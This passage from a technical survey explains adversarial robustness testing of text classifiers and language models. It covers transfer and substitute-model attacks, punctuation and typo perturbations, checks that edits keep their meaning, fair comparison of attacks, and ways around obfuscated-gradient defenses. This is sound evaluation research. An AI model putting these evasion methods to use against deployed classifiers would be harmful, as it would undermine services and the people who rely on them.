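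Much of the success may come from replacing half the text rather than from the gradient, since the success rate in a test on toxic comments rose only slightly as λ increased. The rewriting seemed to preserve the correct label. Four people labeled samples of the sensitive-information texts and were correct on 84 percent of the originals and 82 percent of the rewritten versions. They rated the rewritten texts 3.84 out of 5 for keeping the original meaning.

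### Choosing one punctuation mark

In an earlier attack, Wang, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Punctuation-level Attack*, changed a single punctuation mark. Suppose the attacker may insert any of k marks at any of n positions. Each position allows k different texts, so there are kn candidates. With eight marks and ten positions, the film review has 80. After one insertion there are n + 1 positions, so two insertions can happen in

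k²n(n + 1) = 64 × 10 × 11 = 7,040

ways. Even with a single insertion, the sentences in their tests had an average of 363 to 1,161 candidates, depending on the dataset.

To choose among these without querying the target about each one, the researchers first train a substitute on labels that the target gave to other texts. They run only the original text through the substitute, which gives a vector for it. They then approximate every candidate by combining vectors, for example by adding them:

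E(candidate) = E(text) + E(position) + E(mark).

The attacker can reuse the vectors for the marks and compute those for the positions from a formula, which avoids running all kn candidates through the substitute. A second model, the predictor, is trained on examples of edits that did or did not change a label. It compares each candidate's vector with the original's and estimates the chance of success. The attacker sends the candidate with the highest estimate.

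The table gives the success rates for inserting one mark.

| Task | Target | Best candidate only | Best five | All candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the sentence grammatical? | ELECTRA | 67.4% | 73.8% | 90.8% |
| Is the sentence grammatical? | XLM-R | 28.8% | 63.6% | 93.7% |
| Do two questions mean the same? | DistilBERT | 14.7% | 22.7% | 47.2% |
| Does one sentence follow from another? | RoBERTa | 8.4% | 26.2% | 66.7% |

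The high rates in the first two rows are poor evidence of model errors, because a misplaced comma can make a grammatical sentence ungrammatical. In one of the paper's examples, the attack inserts a comma into "guilty of murder" and the model changes its answer to "unacceptable", which seems right. The other two tasks suit the attack better because a stray comma rarely changes what a sentence implies.

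### Zero queries but many iterations

An attack that searches on a substitute model may send the target just one edited text, as a zero-iteration test with a predetermined typo does. The zero-iteration test involves no search on any model, but the Victim Data-based Attack can run 40 searches to produce that one text.

The attacks also differ in what the attacker needs beforehand:

| Attack | What the attacker needs | Texts sent to the target for each original |
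|---|---|---|
| Victim Data-based Attack | The texts to change, or others like them | 1 |
| Q-FAKER | The task, and labeled data for it | 1 |
| Punctuation attack | Sample texts with the target's labels | 1 |
| SEP-Attack | Several classifiers for the same task | Up to 10 |
| T-PGD | A substitute BERT and the target's labels during the search | Often hundreds |

The punctuation attack is zero-query only if we don't count the queries used to label the substitute's training data. T-PGD, by Yuan and colleagues, is not zero-query either, because it tests promising candidates on the target and stops when one works. Its success rates measure how well a substitute can guide a label-only search, not how often a text transfers on the first try.

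*SEP-Attack* searches on four substitute models, then sends up to ten texts to the target and counts a success if any of them works. On 100 Yelp reviews, it succeeded on 75.3 percent against Google Cloud's sentiment service and 64.1 percent against Alibaba Cloud's. Against three language models, including GPT-3.5, it succeeded on 64 to 73 percent of Yelp reviews. The success rate with a single try would be lower, as with the best of ten typos.

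### Turning searched edits into a fixed test

A search on a substitute model can also produce edits that other people can reuse. Yuan, Zheng and colleagues searched for word replacements of this kind, using six models together as the substitute. For each possible swap, such as "brilliant" to "brainy", they measured how much it lowered the score for the right label and raised the scores for wrong ones, averaged over the training texts. They turned the swaps with the largest effects into fixed rules.

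These rules flipped an average of 69.0 percent of news labels across all 63 classifiers without querying the targets, about as many as PWWS flipped with 176 queries per text. Against the BERT family, they flipped only 33.0 percent, while the attack by Alzantot and colleagues flipped 65.5 percent with 498 queries.

In *Reasoning Robustness of LLMs to Adversarial Typographical Errors*, Gan, Zhao and colleagues (2024) built a benchmark called R²ATA in a similar way. They used gradients to find the words in a question that mattered most to Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model. They then tried random typos in those words by substituting neighboring keys, doubling or dropping letters, and adding spaces. After each round they kept the typo that most raised the probability of the reply "Sorry, I'm unable to answer the question." They saved the edited questions and gave them to other models.

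The table shows the percentage of GSM8K school mathematics problems that each model solved. The figures for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 come from samples of only 100 problems, so small differences in those figures are uncertain.

| Model | Original | 1 typo | 2 typos | 4 typos | 8 typos |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B (searched directly) | 43.7 | 38.6 | 35.4 | 27.1 | 19.2 |
| Vicuna-33B | 38.2 | 35.3 | 32.6 | 26.4 | 22.5 |
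| Mixtral-8×7B | 68.5 | 66.7 | 62.8 | 57.9 | 53.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 72 | 68 | 66 | 62 | 58 |
| GPT-4 | 88 | 87 | 86 | 84 | 81 |

Four typos found by searching on Mistral lowered Vicuna-33B's accuracy from 38.2 to 26.4 percent. Typos in random places lowered it only to 37.4 percent, so most of the loss came from weaknesses that Vicuna shared with Mistral. On two other benchmarks, the four typos found by search lowered Vicuna's accuracy by 9.6 points (BBH) and 7.8 points (MMLU).

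A frozen set like this has the practical advantages of a fixed edit, but it is harder for models that resemble Mistral, so a model's rank on it depends partly on how closely it resembles Mistral.

The models in the table are old, and more recent typo tests show that the choice of questions matters too. In *LANTERN* (2026), accuracy on MMLU fell steadily as typos became more frequent, but there was no clear trend on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions. Small models may be guessing on many of those, which would leave few right answers for typos to turn wrong. Gan and colleagues note that their typos suit alphabetic languages with spaces between words. *Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2026) tests Korean errors, including errors in the letters that make up syllables. These errors lowered the accuracy of a small Korean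 model, EXAONE-2.4B, from 31.5 percent to between 24.2 and 30.7 percent, depending on the kind.

### When transfer fails

Transfer tends to fail when the target has a different tokenizer, architecture or task from the substitute. It can also fail when the edit only just changes the substitute's label. Wang, Liang and colleagues give the example of an edit that lowers the substitute's probability for its original answer from 0.52 to 0.47. This changes the substitute's label, but it may not change the target's if the target has a slightly different decision boundary. They exclude such cases by requiring the probability to fall by at least 0.35.

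If the target answers correctly, it may be robust, or the attacker may have used a poor substitute or a poor search. The results for *SEP-Attack* show how much the search can matter. An older transfer attack, which ran TextFooler on a group of substitutes, fooled an LSTM news classifier on 6.4 percent of texts. SEP-Attack fooled the same classifier on 63.2 percent. Both attacks could send up to ten texts. A tester who had only the older attack might have concluded that the classifier was very robust.

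The improvement probably came from the longer search. SEP-Attack changes more words than the limit allows, undoes the least useful changes, and repeats this ten times for each of four ways of weighting the substitutes. It also has a method for choosing which candidates to send, but removing that method lowered the success rate against BERT on news only from 58.8 to 58.4 percent.

The punctuation attack gives an even more direct comparison, because the single try and the exhaustive search used the same kind of edit on the same model. The predictor's first choice failed to change RoBERTa's answer on more than 90 percent of sentence pairs, but the exhaustive search found an insertion that changed it for two thirds of the pairs.

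GPT-4's small losses on R²ATA are weak evidence that it could handle typos, because Gan and colleagues searched for typos that confused Mistral, and GPT-4 may have had different weaknesses. They conclude that typos hardly affect a model with human-like comprehension, but Zhu and colleagues found that ordinary typos still hurt the newer GPT-5.4.

A tester can learn more from a failed transfer by sending the same texts to a third model that played no part in the search. If the texts fool the third model but not the target, the edits do transfer, and the target resists at least this set. If they fool neither, the search probably found quirks of the substitute, and the tester has learned little about the target.

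## Checking the changed texts and comparing the settings

An attack's measured success rate can be too high because some edits changed the right answer. Two attacks' success rates can also differ for reasons other than what the attackers knew, such as a longer synonym list or a larger query budget. A tester has to rule out both problems before drawing conclusions about the model.

### Why searches collect invalid edits

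Searches are especially likely to pick edits that change the right answer, because they keep whatever changes the label. Suppose 5 percent of the candidate edits reverse a review's sentiment, and the classifier changes its label for 90 percent of those. Suppose also that only 1 percent of the valid edits fool it. The share of label changes that come from invalid edits is then

(0.05 × 0.90) / (0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.01) ≈ 0.83.

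Although 95 percent of the candidates were valid, 83 percent of the apparent successes were invalid. The invalid share grows as a model becomes more robust, because fewer valid edits fool it. Testers therefore need to check the texts that fooled the model, not a random sample of all the edits.

### Similarity scores and grammar checkers

Most attacks check meaning automatically. A sentence encoder, which is a model that turns a whole text into one vector, processes the original and the changed text. The similarity score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors u and v:

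cos(u, v) = u · v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖).

If the embeddings of the original and changed texts are u = (3, 4) and v = (4, 3), their cosine similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. The attack rejects an edit if this similarity is below a threshold. Many attacks also compare the embeddings of the old and new words in the same way.

Both scores can miss a change of meaning. One vector summarizes the whole text, so reversing a single word in a long review may barely move it. Words with opposite meanings can also have similar embeddings. Morris and colleagues note that the scores from TextFooler's sentence encoder correlate at 0.78 with human ratings on a standard benchmark. An encoder with that correlation can still make many errors, so an attack that tries many candidates is likely to find some that it overrates. In one of their examples, TextFooler changed "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to "a baffling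 and surprisingly sappy motorbike", and the classifier's label went from positive to negative, which seems correct for the new text.

Some attacks use a language model such as BERT to suggest replacements for a hidden word. *BERT is Robust!* (2021) points out that a suggestion can fit the sentence but change its meaning. For example, "dreadful" fits "the acting is truly ___" as well as "wonderful" does. For the paper, crowd workers rated 100 word swaps from each of several attacks without context, and another 100 with the surrounding words visible. In both cases, they tended to disagree that the new word kept the meaning.

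Grammar checkers can find errors that an attack introduces. Morris and colleagues ran LanguageTool, a free rule-based checker, on texts from two attacks. It found more errors in the changed text than in the original for 50 percent of TextFooler's texts and 32 percent of those from the attack by Alzantot and colleagues. Some were errors that people rarely make, such as "a grates, lanky flick" for "a grating, emaciated flick". Passing the check is no evidence that an edit kept the meaning, because "the acting is truly dreadful" is grammatical even if the original sentence praised the acting.

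Correct grammar is also the wrong requirement for some tests. *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* (2021) gives the example of an attack that imitates the errors of non-native speakers. The survey describes a more useful check for misspellings, which is to run a spell-checker on the changed text and see whether the attack still works.

### What stricter checks did to TextFooler

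In 2020, Morris and colleagues asked people whether the changes to a text preserved its meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). They avoided asking how similar the two texts were, since people may call two sentences similar even when they differ by one crucial word. The average score was 3.28 for TextFooler's changes and 2.70 for those made by the attack from Alzantot and colleagues. Both averages are below 4, the rating for "agree".

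They then built a stricter version of TextFooler with the same search. It raised the minimum similarity between swapped words from 0.5 to 0.9, required a sentence similarity of 0.98 and rejected any edit that added a grammatical error. The table shows the results against BERT.

| Texts | Meaning rating, original TextFooler | Meaning rating, strict version | Success rate, original TextFooler | Success rate, strict version |
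|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| Long film reviews | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp reviews | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |

The limit on word similarity had the largest effect. Removing it raised the strict version's success rate on short film reviews from 10.6 to 52.9 percent, while removing the grammar check raised the rate only to 11.6 percent.

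More than a tenth of TextFooler's successes may have been real, because a threshold of 0.9 also rejects many harmless swaps, and an edit can shift the meaning of a review without changing whether it is positive. To estimate how many were real, researchers have to ask readers for the right label.

### What readers make of the changed texts

In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) asked 378 people to judge reviews of up to 50 words, some original and some changed by one of nine attacks. They labeled the sentiment, guessed whether a computer had altered the text, and later rated from 1 to 4 how well the changes kept the original meaning. Six of the attacks are listed below.

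| Source of the text | Readers gave the original label | Readers thought a computer had altered it | Meaning kept (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original reviews | 88.8% | 21.4% | |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% | 2.47 |
| Faster version of Alzantot and colleagues' attack | 84.2% | 46.5% | 2.67 |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 65.5% | 2.09 |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | 63.9% | 2.07 |
| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% | 1.70 |
| CLARE | 55.4% | 55.9% | 1.70 |
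| All nine attacks | 71.9% | 60.3% | 2.11 |

Readers gave TextFooler's texts the original label almost as often as they did the unchanged texts, despite mediocre ratings for meaning. For BAE and CLARE, which take their replacements from a language model's predictions, readers chose the original label little more than the 50 percent of the time expected from random labeling. The number of changed words had no clear effect on whether readers kept the label, so limiting the size of the edit can't replace checking the label.

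A tester can use the originals to correct for readers' ordinary mistakes. Let h be the share of originals that readers label correctly, a the share of changed texts to which they give the original label, and k the unknown share of changed texts whose right answer is still the same. With two labels,

a = hk + (1 − h)(1 − k), so k = (a + h − 1) / (2h − 1).

For all nine attacks together, k is (0.719 + 0.888 − 1) / 0.776, or about 78 percent. An attack with a measured success rate of 90 percent would have a corrected rate of about 70 percent. The formula assumes that readers make ordinary mistakes equally often on both kinds of text, but readers found the changed texts less clear, so the true k may be higher.

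In the same study, LanguageTool flagged errors in 17.7 percent of the changed texts, while readers who saw a changed text beside its original reported new errors in 40.6 percent. Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that grammatical errors did not make a text more suspicious, but they may have reversed the answers. They asked readers whether a text respects grammar rules, and they appear to have counted "yes" as reporting an error. If "yes" instead means the text is grammatical, readers suspected 73.0 percent of the texts they found ungrammatical and 44.6 percent of those they found grammatical.

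TextFooler's edits damaged the texts more on another task. For *Model-tuning Via Prompts Makes NLP Models Adversarially Robust* (2023), graduate students answered yes-or-no questions about passages. Their accuracy was 85 percent on the original passages and 74 percent on altered ones that had fooled a model trained to resist attacks. The formula gives a k of about 84 percent. TextFooler had lowered that model's accuracy from 81.7 to 54.0 percent, but without the invalid successes the accuracy would be closer to 58 percent.

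The rates at which changed texts keep their label are hard to compare across studies. For *A Constraint-Enforcing Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers* (2024), a small group of readers checked financial sentences and found that 59 percent of one attack's texts and 50 percent of another's kept their label. According to the paper, such rates depend on the instructions, the dataset and how strict the readers are, and there are no standard settings. When attacks are compared, readers should therefore judge the texts from every attack, along with some originals, under the same instructions.

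A more recent check, in *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!* (2025), shows how to handle disagreement. Two people answered questions about changed passages, and a third decided the cases in which only one of them was right. Agreement between the first two was measured with Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

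If two people are each right 80 percent of the time, they will agree by chance on 68 percent of the texts (0.8² + 0.2²). Observed agreement of 84 percent then gives a kappa of only 0.5.

Newer attacks still need such checks, as the 2026 test of LBA showed.

Some of the awkwardness comes from the rules of the attack rather than the algorithm, because even people find it hard to write naturally when they can only swap one word for another. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021), people tried to fool a model by replacing single words and got immediate feedback from it. Their texts were about as natural and grammatical as those of four automatic attacks.

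### Timing readers on punctuation

An attack that inserts punctuation does not need to find synonyms. *Using Punctuation as an Adversarial Attack on Deep Learning-Based NLP Systems* (Formento, Foo et al., 2023) tested insertions on three tasks, five datasets and six models. Apostrophes and hyphens lowered accuracy more than extra letters did and left the similarity scores higher. Grammar checking did not stop the attack.

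They also timed people with the Test of Word Reading Efficiency. Texts with only one type of inserted punctuation mark were much faster to read than texts with inserted letters. These timings are useful because similarity scores can't measure how tiring a text is to decipher, even when it keeps its meaning. However, someone still has to check that the change doesn't affect the right answer. A reader can get through "won-derful" quickly, but the hyphen might matter if the task is to judge grammar.

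### Comparing attacks fairly

A fair comparison uses the same texts, the same allowed edits, the same meaning checks and a stated budget. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *TextAttack*, present a toolkit that makes this easier by dividing every attack into four parts:

- The goal defines success, such as any wrong label.
- The constraints define which edits are acceptable.
- The transformation proposes edits, such as synonyms from a list.
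- The search decides which proposals to try and keep.

To measure the value of access, a tester can keep the first three parts fixed. For the ten-word review, the goal might be any wrong label, the constraints might allow two changed words, and the transformation might offer five synonyms for each word. Only the search then depends on what the attacker sees:

| Access to the target | Search over the same synonyms |
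|---|---|
| None | Replace the longest word with the first synonym on its list |
| Label | Try random pairs of swaps until the label changes, then undo any swap that isn't needed |
| Probabilities | Try all 50 single swaps, keep the most damaging one, then try the other words |
| Weights | Rank the 50 swaps with the gradient, run the best few, then compute a new gradient |

Ready-made attacks usually differ in more than their search method. In TextAttack, HotFlip's gradient is part of the transformation, so replacing TextFooler with HotFlip also changes which words the attack proposes. In the documentation, TextAttack's developers advise against comparing the ready-made attacks directly, because their constraints differ.

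*Searching for a Search Method* (Yoo, Morris and colleagues, 2020) used the toolkit to compare searches under equal conditions. The table shows success rates against BERT on 500 short film reviews. Every search in a column uses that column's source of synonyms and meaning checks. WordNet and HowNet are databases of word meanings. The query counts are averages for successful attacks with HowNet.

| Search | Similar embeddings | WordNet | HowNet | Queries with HowNet |
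|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words in random order | 17.6% | 53.4% | 48.8% | 49 |
| Words ranked by gradient | 19.8% | 53.4% | 56.6% | 46 |
| Words ranked by deletion, as in TextFooler | 17.0% | 54.0% | 53.6% | 59 |
| Greedy search over all words | 20.6% | 59.4% | 78.6% | 214 |
| Beam search, 8 texts | 21.8% | 65.8% | 81.2% | 632 |
| Particle swarm, which combines 60 texts | 21.8% | 65.4% | 82.4% | 2,039 |

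TextFooler's word ranking succeeded on 17 to 54 percent of the reviews, depending on the allowed edits. Someone who changed the search and the synonyms together could easily credit the wrong one for a change in success. Morris and colleagues found such a case. TextFooler's reported success rate was higher than that of the older attack by Alzantot and colleagues, but under TextFooler's constraints the older search succeeded on 95.0 percent of short film reviews and TextFooler's search on 91.1 percent. TextFooler's apparent advantage in success had come from looser constraints, but its search did need far fewer queries, 77 per text compared with about 3,226.

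The budget therefore matters as much as the constraints. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) recommends comparing attacks at either the same budget or the same success rate. The natural unit of budget is the query for an attacker who can only query the model, and computation for one who has the weights. A backward pass takes roughly twice as much computation as a forward pass, so TextFooler's 41 queries on the ten-word review would take as much as about 13 rounds of a gradient attack with one forward and one backward pass per round.

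### Why more knowledge can't hurt the best attack

Let S(K) be the highest success rate that any attack could achieve with knowledge K, for given texts, allowed edits and budget. As noted earlier, an attacker can ignore extra knowledge, so this rate cannot fall as K grows:

S(nothing) ≤ S(labels) ≤ S(probabilities) ≤ S(weights).

The argument requires that each attacker know everything the previous one knows. This condition can fail when an attacker uses a substitute model. An attacker with thousands of labeled reviews and a good substitute may beat one with ten queries and no data, because each has something the other lacks.

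Measured success can fall when the attacker knows more about the model, because no practical search finds every adversarial example. Suppose the best possible attack would succeed on 75 percent of reviews if the attacker could see the model's output probabilities, and on 80 percent if the attacker could also see its weights. If the actual score-based attack falls 10 percentage points short and the gradient attack falls 25 points short, their measured success rates are 65 and 55 percent.

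Yoo and colleagues similarly found that ranking words by deleting each one, or by replacing it with an unknown-word token, worked at least as well as ranking them by gradient in 12 of 15 comparisons. These attacks used the gradient only to order the words, and all of them tested the synonyms with queries. A large gradient at a word means the loss is sensitive there, but the available synonyms may not move the embedding in a direction that raises the loss.

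*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) recommends comparing attacks text by text as well as by their averages. Suppose a gradient attack flips 60 of 100 reviews, a score-based attack flips 50, and 35 reviews are in both groups. Together they flip 60 + 50 − 35 = 75 reviews. Someone with the weights could run both attacks, so 75 percent is a better estimate of the model's weakness than 60. The 15 reviews that only the score-based attack flipped are the ones to investigate.

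### When a weaker attack wins

If a black-box search or a fixed edit beats a gradient attack under the same allowed edits, the gradients may be misleading. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) found this problem in seven of nine defenses for image classifiers. Their adapted attacks defeated six completely and one partly.

The film-review classifier can show how this happens. The slope of the loss with respect to the positive score is −(1 − p), where p is the probability of "positive". With scores of 2.2 and 0, p is 0.90 and the slope is −0.10. If a developer multiplies both scores by 20, their difference becomes 44 and 1 − p is about 10⁻¹⁹. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds p to 1, so the computed slope is zero and the gradient gives an attacker no direction. The multiplication changes no labels, so every adversarial example still works.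 A score-based attack may also fail, since many edits leave the reported probability at 1, but a label-only attack works as well as before. An attacker with the weights can fix the problem by using the scores from before the multiplication.

Athalye and colleagues describe other causes. A defense may include a step with no useful gradient, such as a spell-checker in front of the classifier. The attacker can run the spell-checker normally but skip it when computing the gradient, on the assumption that it leaves most of the text unchanged. If the defense changes its input at random, the attacker can average the gradients over many random versions.

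"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" lists five warning signs: one-step attacks beat multi-step attacks, black-box attacks beat white-box ones, random sampling finds examples that gradients miss, larger edits don't increase success, and unlimited edits don't reach 100 percent success. The last sign applies directly to text, because an attack that may replace every word can turn a positive review into a negative one. If the model's label never changes, the attack isn't working properly.

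When a black-box attack outperforms a gradient attack, this is weaker evidence of misleading gradients in text models than in image models. The gradient estimate can be wrong for a whole-word swap even in an ordinary model, so the tester should check for simpler explanations first. Carlini and colleagues suggest doubling the number of steps to see whether success still rises, and running the same attack on a similar model without the defense. If the gradient attack does worse than the black-box attack on both models, it is probably weak, but if it does worse only on the defended model, misleading gradients become more likely.

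The tester can also take a swap that succeeded in the black-box search and compare the gradient's estimate with the actual rise in loss. If the estimate was high but the white-box attack never tried the swap, the fault is in that attack's search. If the estimate was low or negative, the gradient was misleading for that swap.

A defense can pass all five tests and still have misleading gradients. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warn against treating the list as conclusive, particularly for defenses that add random noise inside the network. Passing the tests is therefore only moderate evidence that a gradient attack was a fair test.

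### Noise in the measurements

The gap between two attacks may also be due to chance. Beyer and colleagues discuss tests of safety training, but their points about measurement also apply to accuracy tests. If an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 texts, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 41.7 to 58.3 percent. Halving its width would take about four times as many texts. Running both attacks on the same texts helps because the tester can then use the paired statistics described earlier. A small sample can be enough when the effect is large.

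Settings that papers often leave out can also affect an attack's measured success rate. Beyer and colleagues ran one attack on one model with several reasonable choices of prompt format, token filtering and numerical precision, and the success rate varied between 71 and 85 percent. A ten-point difference between two papers may therefore come entirely from such settings rather than from the attacks.

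Sampling adds more variation. Setting the temperature to 0 reduces it, but most people don't use language models that way. Beyer and colleagues suggest drawing several answers under realistic settings and judging each one separately. This gives an error rate for each text instead of a single verdict of right or wrong.

When answers are free text, another model often judges whether they are right, and its mistakes can favor one attack. Suppose two attacks each cause real errors on 40 percent of texts, and the judge detects 90 percent of those errors. It wrongly reports an error in 5 percent of the right answers under the first attack and 25 percent under the second, perhaps because the second makes the model write in an unusual style. The measured rates are

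0.40 × 0.90 + 0.60 × 0.05 = 39 percent

0.40 × 0.90 + 0.60 × 0.25 = 51 percent.

The 12-point difference comes entirely from the judge. Beyer and colleagues compared two judges on more than five million answers and found that the attack success rates based on their verdicts differed by up to 25 percent for particular attacks. They recommend checking about 100 answers by hand for each new attack. That is enough to find a large bias but not a small one, since 10 mistakes in 100 answers are compatible with a true error rate of about 5 to 18 percent.

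### Choosing a setting

The table compares the settings for the ten-word review. The query counts include the query on the original text, and each success is counted on the assumption that the edit did not change the correct answer.

| Setting | What the attacker knows | Calls on the ten-word review | What a success shows | What a failure shows | When to choose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed change | Nothing learned from the target | 2 queries | This edit causes an error without any search | The model withstands this edit on this text | To compare models or versions, or to imitate ordinary mistakes |
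| Score-based search | The probability of each label | About 41 queries with TextFooler | An outsider who sees probabilities can find an error | This search found nothing within its budget | To test a service that returns probabilities |
| Label-only search | The final label | Often 50 to 1,000 queries | An outsider who sees only answers can find an error | The search or budget may have been too small | To test a service that hides probabilities, or to check for misleading scores and gradients |
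| Gradient search | The weights | 1 forward and 1 backward pass to rank 299,990 swaps, then 1 forward pass to check the best | An error exists that anyone could cause by sending the text, though an outsider might not find it | Good evidence of robustness only if the gradients are sound and other searches also fail | To look for weaknesses before release, or to test an open-weight model |
| Substitute search | Another model for a similar task | Any number on the substitute, 2 queries to the target | The models share a weakness that an outsider can exploit without exploratory queries | Little, because the substitute or the search may have been poor | To test what an attacker could do without exploratory queries |
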